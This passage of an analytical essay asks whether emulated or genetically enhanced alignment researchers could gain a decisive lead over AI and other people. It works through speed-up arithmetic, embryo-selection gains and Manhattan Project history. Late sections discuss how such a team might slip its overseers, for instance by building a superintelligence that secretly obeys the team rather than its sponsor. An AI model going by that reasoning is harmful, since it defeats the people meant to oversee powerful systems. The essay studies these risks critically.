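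Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form than one might expect. A ruler could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with billions of copies of one tested mind, and assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Several superorganisms could also create a singleton together by signing a treaty and having joint teams of their copies check compliance.

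The 50 researchers in the example are different people, however, so they would form 50 lineages rather than one superorganism, with the ordinary disagreements of a small department. To get the trust that Shulman describes, the project would have to fill the team with copies of one or two people. But copies share blind spots as well as loyalties, and Yudkowsky and Soares's main complaint about today's scientists is that they fool themselves. A team of copies would be more united than a mixed team but probably worse at noticing its own mistakes, so it would be better suited to exercising power than to doing alignment research.

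### From a four-year lead to 4,000 years

Salamon and Shulman's argument about lead time does not depend on superorganisms. Salamon's example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If the first developer of emulation has the same lead and enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, "that four-year lead time turns into four thousand years". She wants that time used for safety, because developers in a close race are tempted to skip precautions that a leader this far ahead would have time to take.

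The sum is right if the emulations run at full speed from the first day and the rivals stay four years behind. With 50 researchers and one per cent of today's chips, the speed-up would be about eightfold, and a four-year lead would become about 32 years. That is roughly one long career for each researcher, which would be extremely useful for alignment but far short of 4,000 years. Soviet spies inside the American bomb project also shortened its lead, which weakens the bomb as an example. Shulman has acknowledged that the secret was hard to keep because many of the nuclear scientists sympathised with communism. A spy in an emulation project could steal the files containing the researchers as well as the plans.

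Bostrom also thinks emulations would extend the front-runner's lead, which might let that group develop AI with little disturbance from anyone else, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his book from Grace's reading group. Salamon likewise regards emulation as a step towards something stronger, because if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can do it sooner.

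But Bostrom also suggests that emulations might bring a slower take-off than AI would, perhaps because they would be faster and more numerous than people but not qualitatively smarter. A slower take-off would give rivals time to catch up and make it more likely that several powers share the world. Grace doubts that the take-off would be slower, and thinks there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. One possible reason is that a half-finished emulation may be worth very little, while a finished one can do a skilled job.

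### Hanson's objections

Hanson, who has written about emulations for longer than almost anyone, expects them to transform the economy but not to produce a ruler. *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, separates the general claim that evolution favours ever larger groups with shared values from the narrower claim that emulations are especially well suited to forming such groups.

Hanson argues against the general claim by pointing to what has happened so far. Values are more uniform within one animal's brain than within its family or species, and more uniform in a team or firm than in a nation. Winners in biology and business often enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that can be copied into every part of a large mind with almost no effort. In a real mind, values may be tangled up with everything else and may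 change as its parts adapt to different work. Finding and correcting the differences could take a great deal of effort. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. If the benefits of sharing values do outweigh the difficulties, Hanson says, it follows only that groups should be somewhat larger than they are now, not that one group should cover the world.

Hanson's main objection to the narrower claim is that a lineage that keeps restarting from one central version will innovate less. Copies given different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned back into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that a project could make people much more loyal without a tradeoff. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so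 making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long accepted that they could starve if their land did not yield enough, without belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could likewise agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its own upkeep. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little extra. Hanson concedes that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained person and would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he sees no further free gains in coordination from shared values.

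This reply is strongest against the idea that superorganisms would grow until one of them ran everything, and weaker against a small team. Hanson agrees that loyalty is possible within teams and firms, and 50 researchers who needed to stay united for a few calendar months would not have to unite a planet. His point about merging still applies to them. If they split up to work on different parts of alignment, somebody has to put the parts together, and nobody can do that by combining brains.

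### A world of competing emulations

In a blog debate with Shulman and Yudkowsky in November 2008, Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would try to build a working emulation once a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, he expected the news to bring enormous investment to its competitors. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

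The first emulations would be expensive, and the leading group would work to make them cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. It would start to sell their labour as soon as they cost less than workers in some well-paid profession, because the revenue would be too large to resist. Customers and regulators might take months or years to adjust, and secrets would leak in the meantime. The first group to make a working emulation might not be the first to make an affordable one, and a third group might later make them more cheaply than either.

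In this scenario, the winners are extremely rich, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But many firms and nations still own emulations. Fast minds work throughout the economy, which settles into a much higher rate of growth. No single group takes over the world unless a strong world government or a powerful cartel already exists.

Shulman replied that copying is an easy way to build a cartel. The first group could scan a few skilled people who shared its aims, then replace its thousands of assorted experts with millions of copies who agreed from the start. Hanson thought a profit-seeking firm would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He added that even twins fight. Shulman found it hard to believe that profit would decide who was copied, because a government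 that understood what was happening would nationalise the firm.

They also disagreed about research. Shulman described the feedback with a simple equation. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation, measured in researcher-years, *h* the project's hardware, and *e*(*s*) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, given that knowledge. Then knowledge grows at the rate

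d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, so that *e* = *ks*, knowledge doubles every 0.69/(*kh*) years, and ten times as much hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If *e* rises faster than *s*, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if the easy improvements run out, *e* levels off and knowledge grows only at a steady pace. Shulman argued that when emulations first became cheaper than human engineers, thousands of those engineers would still be making good progress. Replacing them with millions of emulated engineers should therefore bring large further gains, even with diminishing returns.

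Hanson answered that this ignores opportunity cost. An hour that an emulated engineer spends on the owner's research is an hour the owner cannot sell, so the research costs the owner the market price, as it would anyone else. Being good at making emulations then gives no advantage in making cheaper ones. This argument is sound if there is a market in emulated labour. Shulman replied that the owner might not sell, because selling would risk losing control of the technology, while a few more months of private improvement could make it far more valuable. A safety team would have even less reason to sell, since it isn't working for profit.

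### What would decide between them

A lead as short as Hanson estimates would protect the rest of the world only if the emulations ran slowly during it. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation does a thousand years of thinking in a year, and at 10,000 it does 833 years of thinking in a month. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether hardware or neuroscience holds emulation back longest. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be few, slow and expensive, and rivals will have time to copy them before they become fast. If knowledge of the brain comes last, many chips may already be idle or redirectable when the first emulation works, and the leader could run it at high speed almost at once.

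Salamon thinks neuroscience is more likely than hardware to be the bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* supports her view, because biologists still can't emulate its 300 neurons and a shortage of chips is clearly not the reason. But a neuroscience bottleneck helps the team only if a spiking model, or something close to it, is detailed enough. If an emulation has to model the chemistry inside each cell, hardware will be the obstacle for a long time regardless of progress in neuroscience, and Hanson's slower, more competitive world becomes much more likely.

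The size of the software savings matters for the same reason. If engineers can cut the computing power a spiking emulation needs by a factor of a thousand, the full team would fit on about 500,000 H100s, a little over one per cent of today's capacity, although the problem of distance would remain. How copies would behave after years of different work is also an empirical question, and the closest evidence Shulman and Hanson have comes from twins, armies and firms. The first emulation project could test this cheaply, but by then it would already have the technology whose dangers the test was meant to measure.

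Who owns the chips may matter more than any of this. A team that needed even one per cent of the world's AI hardware could not work unnoticed, and whoever supplied the chips could slow the researchers down or switch them off. Shulman expected the supplier to be a government. In his scenario, the state would employ the researchers and hold the lead, and they would run fast enough to have centuries to think only as long as the state kept supplying the hardware.

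## How large a lead biological enhancement would give

Enhanced researchers would have a smaller lead than an emulated team in almost every way. They would think at human speed, and a project could not copy its best researcher, restore her to a state in which she was working well, or test a thousand ways of teaching her. If the project enhanced embryos, rivals would have about two decades to raise their own researchers before its staff grew up. However, enhanced researchers would need no special hardware, so nobody could slow them down by withholding chips, and a spy could not steal them by copying files.

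The enhanced people might then decline to work on alignment. The philosopher Marcelo de Araujo points out in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* (2020) that the people genetic enhancement affects most do not yet exist, so they cannot consent to it. They will not have agreed to work on alignment either. Some would prefer other careers, such as medicine or music, and those who did join could fall out with one another, resign, or take a better offer from an AI company.

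Enhanced people might help enhance the next generation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. A participant in *SRG 4*, another session of Grace's reading group, rewrote the argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. It still works with people, but enhanced embryos must grow up before they can help with the next round. Three rounds would take about sixty years, and other countries could copy each improvement in the meantime.

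### Choosing among embryos

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much embryo selection could add to intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they put the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 11.5 IQ points. The paper concludes that selection alone may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years.

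The arithmetic behind such estimates is short. Let *v* be the share of the population's variation in intelligence that a genetic score can predict. About half of the genetic variation lies between families and half between siblings, and only the second half helps a couple who are choosing among their own embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

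15 × √(*v*/2)

The best-scoring of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.51. The expected gain is this number multiplied by the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted trait values. That standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the share of variation the score predicts, so a score must predict four times as much variation to double the gain.

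Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, equivalent to a *v* of 50 per cent. Later writers use lower figures. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts published scores for IQ at 4.9 per cent and argues that even an ideal score of the usual kind could not exceed 14 per cent. The independent researcher Gwern uses a ceiling of 33 per cent in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. The table applies the formula to each figure.

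| Share of variation predicted | Basis | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Published scores, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 1.3 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 14% | Ceiling in the same post | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 33% | Ceiling used by Gwern | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

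Predictors have improved since 2019, when *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues) put the expected gain at only about 2.5 points. The six to nine points quoted for Herasight's predictor fall roughly between the table's second and third rows, if the couple has ten embryos. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of much stronger enhancement, estimates 6 points from 10 embryos and 11.5 from 200. On those figures, a couple would need 200 embryos to get the gain Shulman and Bostrom expected from ten.

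The 14 per cent ceiling is probably too low. Large genetic studies tend to use short intelligence tests, and the same person's score on a short test varies a good deal from day to day. If only 60 per cent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people, the ceiling rises to about 23 per cent and the gain from ten embryos to about eight points. But ten healthy embryos is optimistic. Gwern puts the typical number at around five, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When he modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, a theoretical gain of about three points fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

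Even without such losses, selection would not take anyone past the existing human range. Suppose a couple's children would average an IQ of 145, and choosing the best of ten embryos adds seven points, for an expected IQ of 152. If scores worldwide followed the standard bell curve, about two million people alive today would already score above that.

### Methods that nobody has used on people

Going further would take something like iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best of a batch of embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the cycle. Nobody would be born until the last round. Shulman and Bostrom allow six months or less for each set of sperm and eggs to mature, so ten rounds might take about five years. At six points a round, the total gain would be 60 points, minus whatever was lost as earlier rounds used up the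 useful variation. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors, and the children might be only distantly related to the couples who raised them.

According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. De Araujo wrote in 2020 that Japanese researchers had made eggs from mouse skin cells in 2016 and bred healthy, fertile mice from them, but that nobody had started a human pregnancy this way. The technique is still at the research stage. Gwern roughly guesses that the whole process would take more than ten years of development and between $1 million and $100 million. He thinks a simpler use of the same technique, making hundreds of eggs for one couple and selecting once, could add 15 to 30 points in practice.

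Gene editing requires knowing which genetic variants affect intelligence, whereas selection only requires knowing which ones predict it. A variant may predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that affects it. Selection can still use such a variant, but editing it would achieve nothing. Each correct edit adds very little, and each attempt may damage the cell. If an edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 40 points would take 200 edits. The Chinese scientist who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 had targeted a single gene. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells tests used for selection, which competes with editing, but Gwern also thinks that editing does not yet scale beyond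 a few changes.

MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice about Shulman and Bostrom's work, suggests that iterated selection may be the only way of raising intelligence, apart from emulation, with a large enough effect to change the odds that safe AI arrives first. It could raise or lower those odds. A smarter population might be wiser, but it might also speed up AI in general more than safe AI, because the work of building a powerful system is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe.

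### Past the top of the scale

A gain of 60 points is hard to interpret because an IQ score is a rank. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, and one in a billion scores 190 or higher. A score of 205 would correspond to one person in nearly 800 billion, which is several times the number of people who have ever lived. No test can measure a score that high, because there is nobody to calibrate it on, so the figure is only an extrapolation from ordinary people's scores.

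Breeders have made broiler chickens about four times as heavy as birds of the same age in the 1950s, far beyond the range of the original flocks, but the chickens also suffer from lameness and heart trouble. Large increases in intelligence might also bring unexpected problems, since genetic predictors add up the small effects of individual variants, and nobody has observed a person with nearly all the favourable ones. Gwern, who is enthusiastic about the technology, lists the "unclear effects" of such large changes among its disadvantages.

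Researchers do not fully understand the scores even within the normal range. *Science fictions* discusses an analysis of UK Biobank, a large British health study, in which variants that seemed to raise a person's own intelligence tended to go with lower intelligence in carriers' children who did not inherit them (a correlation of −0.59). The post suggests that this is probably due to a hidden bias in the data rather than a real effect. An unexplained bias of that size is a good reason to distrust predictions about people far outside the data.

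It is also unclear how many extra IQ points alignment research would need. John von Neumann never took a modern IQ test, but if he was one in ten million, he would have scored about 178. At that rarity, about 800 people alive today would match his score. Either most of them are working on something other than alignment, or IQ misses much of what made von Neumann exceptional.

### Whether the cleverest people run things

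Sweden has unusually good data on cognitive ability and careers because its army tested nearly every man at 18 for decades. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the results of 1.3 million men to their later careers, including 26,000 who became chief executives. About 17 per cent of men scored at least as high for cognitive ability as the median chief executive of a large company.

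Army psychologists also interviewed each recruit and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings predicted who would become a chief executive better than the intelligence test did. On a combination of both measures and height, the median large-company chief was in the top 5 per cent. Yet managers who scored higher than he did, but did not run a large company during the seven-year study, outnumbered large-company chiefs by more than 100 to one. This is partly because there are few large companies to run, but if intelligence alone decided who ran them, their chiefs would have scored much nearer the top on the intelligence test.

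Intelligence still helps people reach powerful positions. About 17 per cent of the large-company chiefs were in the top 4 per cent for cognitive ability, so men in that top group were roughly five times as likely as other men to reach such a post. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó et al., 2017) found that Swedish politicians are also cleverer on average than the people they represent. The advantage seems to fade at the top of the pay scale. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study of 59,387 Swedish men in which ability rose with pay across the middle of the range but not among the highest earners.

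We can learn little about genius from these studies, because the army's scale had only nine bands and the highest included everyone in the top 4 per cent. Many able people may also not want power. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that a large share of the cleverest people cannot imagine working as a chief executive, because the pay does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty. A group that did want power might do better than the averages imply.

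Follow-up studies of exceptionally able children cover higher levels of ability. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on 1,650 Americans who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at about 13. Four decades later, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are much higher than in the general population, but most of the group had ordinary professional careers or none. *SRG 4* cites research by Robertson and colleagues showing that, even within the top 1 per cent, differences in school-age scores predict differences in later occupation.

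### Twenty enhanced researchers

If the harder methods work and twenty people somewhat more capable than von Neumann choose to study alignment, they could transform the field, as small groups of exceptional people have transformed much larger ones. They might also influence AI developers. Tsvibt expects developers to find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who are obviously cleverer and better informed tell them that their work is extremely dangerous, and calls this "proof by intimidation". This influence would be considerable, but developers could still ignore the advice.

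To dominate, the team would have to be good at many other things. A participant in *SRG 4* points out that even someone far smarter than von Neumann would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. Twenty people could cover perhaps a few dozen fields. They would still need money, equipment and thousands of ordinary people willing to follow orders, and nothing in the Swedish data suggests that high scorers get these automatically.

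The enhanced researchers would also have equals outside the team. If only one enhanced child in ten grew up to work on alignment, a project would need 200 children to get its twenty researchers. The other 180 would work for universities, companies and governments, including some that might want to stop the team. An enhancement project couldn't avoid this the way an emulation project can, by copying only the people it trusts. Its lead would shrink further if other people could use the same clinics.

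A single idea might be enough to give someone power, though all this assumes that power comes from being better at many things. Tsvibt thinks humanity cannot yet align AI because it lacks the right ideas. If ordinary researchers cannot come up with those ideas, hiring a thousand more such researchers will not help, and whoever has the ideas first may be the only one to have them for a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who would know when their own solutions were right. Such people could also act on a discovery before anyone else was sure it was real.

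History partly supports this argument. Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first bomb, and had the British Admiralty keep his patent secret. But building the bomb took a government and more than 100,000 workers, and by then scientists in several countries understood the principle. Even Einstein's lead was short at the end. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on general relativity that summer, arrived at nearly the same equations within days of him.

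An idea about AI could be more dangerous than Szilard's, because using it might require only computers. Someone who knew how to build a safe superintelligence would probably also know how to build one that obeyed only its makers. If frontier development had stopped everywhere else, no rival would be close behind, and the officials supervising the team might not understand what it had found. This is the most plausible way for twenty enhanced people to gain decisive power, and it doesn't require them to be better than everyone else at politics or war. They would have to keep the discovery secret until they had enough computing power to use it, and any member could end their lead by resigning or telling a government.

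## From a research lead to control over others

Anyone who argues that a team of enhanced or emulated researchers would dominate the world has to defend four premises:

1. The team is ahead of everyone else, including AI.
2. The team's thinking turns into technology that can override everyone else.
3. The team commands that technology, rather than an employer, a government or the owner of its computers.
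4. Nobody else can respond in time.

The leads estimated so far are over other people, so they support only part of the first premise. All four premises must also hold at the same time, which is difficult because some of the things that would put the team ahead would also leave someone else able to stop it.

### Staying ahead of AI

The best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR, which evaluates AI systems, access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted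 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up too, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than double if it has doubled the pace of progress. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently that power is used. Suppose efficiency gains used to supply half of all progress, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Efficiency then has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work nine times as fast to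 make discoveries three times as fast. Faster researchers also run out of easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally.

An emulation project with one per cent of the world's AI chips would get about an eightfold speed-up. Ordinary people with good AI may already do AI research as fast as an emulated team would on that hardware. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of AI, because an emulation's speed applies to everything the person thinks about, while AI may help much less with the conceptual work that alignment seems to need.

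In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, say they think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

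These forecasts could easily change again. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's models gave a chance of under 4 per cent that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November, and the METR report was the biggest reason for the change. But METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The forecasts could also be years too early without helping the team. Even if the superhuman researcher came twelve years late, it would still arrive before the human upload that Davidad hoped for by 2040, and before today's embryos turn eighteen in 2045.

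AI could also speed up the work on emulation, though probably not by enough. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* ranked the parts of such a project by how soon AI could take them over. The first was turning raw images into wiring diagrams, which deep learning has helped with substantially since 2017. The last was planning the manufacture of a huge number of microscopes and dealing with their breakdowns, which the participant thought would need something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots by itself. An AI able to do the whole project would therefore be more capable than the emulated researchers before any of them existed.

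Emulation research might even help to create that AI. Neuroscientists would probably learn to reproduce parts of a brain, such as the way a patch of cortex learns, before they could turn a preserved brain into a working person. An AI company could use those parts long before anyone had the rest. The resulting system might learn as well as a human without having human motives. A rushed project would make this worse if it used machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge, because training a system that works is easier than training one that works the way a person does.

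The dialogue discusses one shortcut, training a large model to predict a brain's activity directly, as a language model predicts text. Thiergart worried that the result would be powerful but not necessarily aligned, and that it might match human thought in familiar situations but behave unpredictably in new ones. The dialogue also lists the general risk that uploading shares much of its technology with dangerous brain-like AI, but adds that AI may be coming so soon that this argument no longer matters.

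The objection seems right about modelling the brain but weaker about mapping it, because an AI company can do little with a wiring diagram that nobody knows how to interpret. Neuroscience's small contribution to recent AI is weak reassurance, because neuroscientists may not have learned enough about the brain yet, and a project that came close to emulating a person would have learned a great deal.

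### A halt and the people who enforce it

Yudkowsky and Soares want to end the race. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be allowed to exist. They also reject the shortcut of letting the race continue while using today's weaker AI to develop medicine that would make people much cleverer than Einstein.

If the team started as embryos, the halt would have to last about 25 years for its members to grow up and train, and then years or decades more for them to do the work. Throughout that time, somebody would have to track the world's large collections of chips, inspect them, and force unwilling companies and governments to comply. An authority that could keep the whole AI industry closed for forty years could also close an institute of fifty researchers.

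An emulated team would be especially vulnerable to the halt's enforcers, because it would run on the hardware that the halt restricts. It would need an exemption before anyone could switch it on, and the enforcers could withdraw that exemption at any time. Biologically enhanced researchers could think without permission, but they would need computers to turn an idea about AI into a working system.

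However, enforcers who controlled the chips might still fail to control the team. They would presumably have no advanced AI to check the team's work, and they might come to depend on the team for advice about which experiments were dangerous. If the halt rested on a treaty between rival powers, the state that hosted the team might shield it from the others. Oversight could also weaken over forty years as officials retire, budgets shrink and people forget the dangers they had feared.

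A halt would make the team's intellectual lead much more secure but its physical position much weaker. Without a halt, the team would stay ahead only if AI progress stalled on its own, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect that.

### How much thought alone can do

Suppose the team is ahead anyway. Most technology requires experiments as well as thinking, and these limit what a fast thinker can gain. Let *e* be the share of a project's time that goes into experiments at ordinary speed, and let the team do the rest of the work *s* times faster than usual. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

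1 / (*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding more processors. The gain cannot exceed 1/*e*, however large *s* becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time producing candidate designs and a tool makes that step 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would raise this to 1.25.

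The table applies the formula to the eightfold speed-up and to the larger ones that proponents of emulation discuss.

| Share of the work that is experiment | Gain if thought is 8 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10% | 4.7-fold | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 1% | 7.5-fold | 91-fold | 99-fold |
| 0.1% | 7.9-fold | 500-fold | 909-fold |

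A project that would take ordinary scientists ten years might include one year of experiments. A team sped up 10,000 times would finish the nine years of thinking in about eight hours, then wait a year for the results. If experiments made up only 1 per cent of the work, the team would finish the project in just over five weeks. The eightfold team would lose much less of its speed-up to waiting, because thinking would still take up much of its time. Raising the speed-up from 1,000 to 10,000 would take ten times as many chips and, if experiments made up 10 per cent of the work, shorten the project by less than 1 per cent.

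The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that their shares are fixed, and neither is quite true. A team can think while an experiment runs, or think harder beforehand and run fewer experiments, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares admire in Einstein. The clearest evidence of how far thinking can replace experiments comes from AI research, where the experiments are training runs and economists have tried to estimate how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, researchers can replace computing power fairly easily. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

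Cotra's square-root rule lies in between. It would turn a 10,000-fold increase in researchers' speed into 100-fold faster discovery, at least until the easy ideas ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that shortages of data, or of chips for the final training run, could hold back progress. Unlike ordinary researchers, an emulated team must also split its chips between running emulations and running experiments.

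Robots could speed up the experiments themselves. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence for biomedicine and concluded that future AI might make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. If the team's experiments ran 25 times faster, a project that was 10 per cent experiment would go about 245 times faster, instead of 10 times. Such a team would gain far more from a better laboratory than from thinking even faster.

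But 25-fold is the top of the range. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe one robotic system that made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by hand. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, which they estimate is about 40 times the manual rate, largely because it handled 16 samples at once. The eight senior biomedical researchers they interviewed doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. Some delays are biological, such as the time cells take to grow.

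Fast thought is most useful in fields that need little physical experiment. Mathematics and much of cryptography need none. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires a copy of the program and a computer to test it on. At a speed-up of 10,000, a test that takes a hundredth of a second would feel like a wait of 100 seconds, which is tolerable. Designing better AI needs more computing but no factory. Software is therefore the most plausible way for the team to turn thought into power. But breaking into computers would not be enough to govern a country, and the owners of important systems can repair flaws, disconnect machines and use AI for defense.

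A very fast mind could not learn persuasion as quickly as it thinks, because persuasion takes practice on people, who answer at ordinary speed. A ten-minute conversation would last about ten weeks for an emulation running 10,000 times faster than its human partner. A participant in the discussion led by Grace argued that there are few ways to speed up learning how to influence people and that books are little help. The team could rehearse on copies of its own members, but unless it had also scanned some generals or finance ministers, those copies would be a poor guide to what would persuade such people.

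Military power needs much more than thought. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 4 per cent of this went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, and more than 80 per cent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that enriched uranium and made plutonium. If the physicists had thought 10,000 times faster, they would have spent most of the time they saved waiting for plutonium.

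### The scientists and the bomb

The physicists did not control the result either. By the spring of 1945, those at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of their work and had time to worry about how the government would use it. In June a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Leo Szilard, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it much harder to reach an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed instead to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

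Franck took the report to Washington but could not meet Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so he left it with an assistant. A few days later the government's panel of scientific advisers (Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

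Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed it. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate it. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, held the petition until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman probably never saw it. An American aircraft dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves had much more power over Szilard than Szilard had over him. He had security agents follow Szilard, and in 1942 he had tried to have him interned as an enemy alien.

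The scientists disagreed with one another, which made them easier to ignore. In a July poll of 150 of them in Chicago, 46 per cent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, while 15 per cent wanted the armed forces to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. A team of emulated copies might have all voted the same way, but it still would have lacked the aircraft to drop the bomb.

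A few scientists did change events on their own. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were among the Soviet spies who shortened the American lead. The physicists' knowledge let individuals break the state's control, but not take control themselves.

The case is less reassuring for AI. A bomb works for whoever drops it, but a superintelligence would act on the aims its makers had given it, and the officials who had paid for it might have no way to check those aims. If Groves had needed Szilard's assurance that the bomb would go off over the right city, he could hardly have set the petition aside. A team that alone understood how to align a superintelligence might be able to give its sponsor a system that secretly obeyed the team. The team would still have to build the system on the sponsor's computers, watched by people who knew of this risk.

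### Who pays for the emulations

Emulated researchers would depend on a sponsor even before they existed. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad estimated what it would cost to scan one human brain in ten years. His preferred method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its details:

- A brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. The method expands them elevenfold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres.
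- One microscope can image about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so the whole volume would take about 190 trillion seconds of microscope time.
- Ten years is about 300 million seconds, so the project would need about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, the microscopes would cost about $120 billion.

This leaves out research and running costs. At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, slightly larger than Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, by one participant's figure. The participants imagined an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites, partly because it would be hard to find 100,000 technicians in one city.

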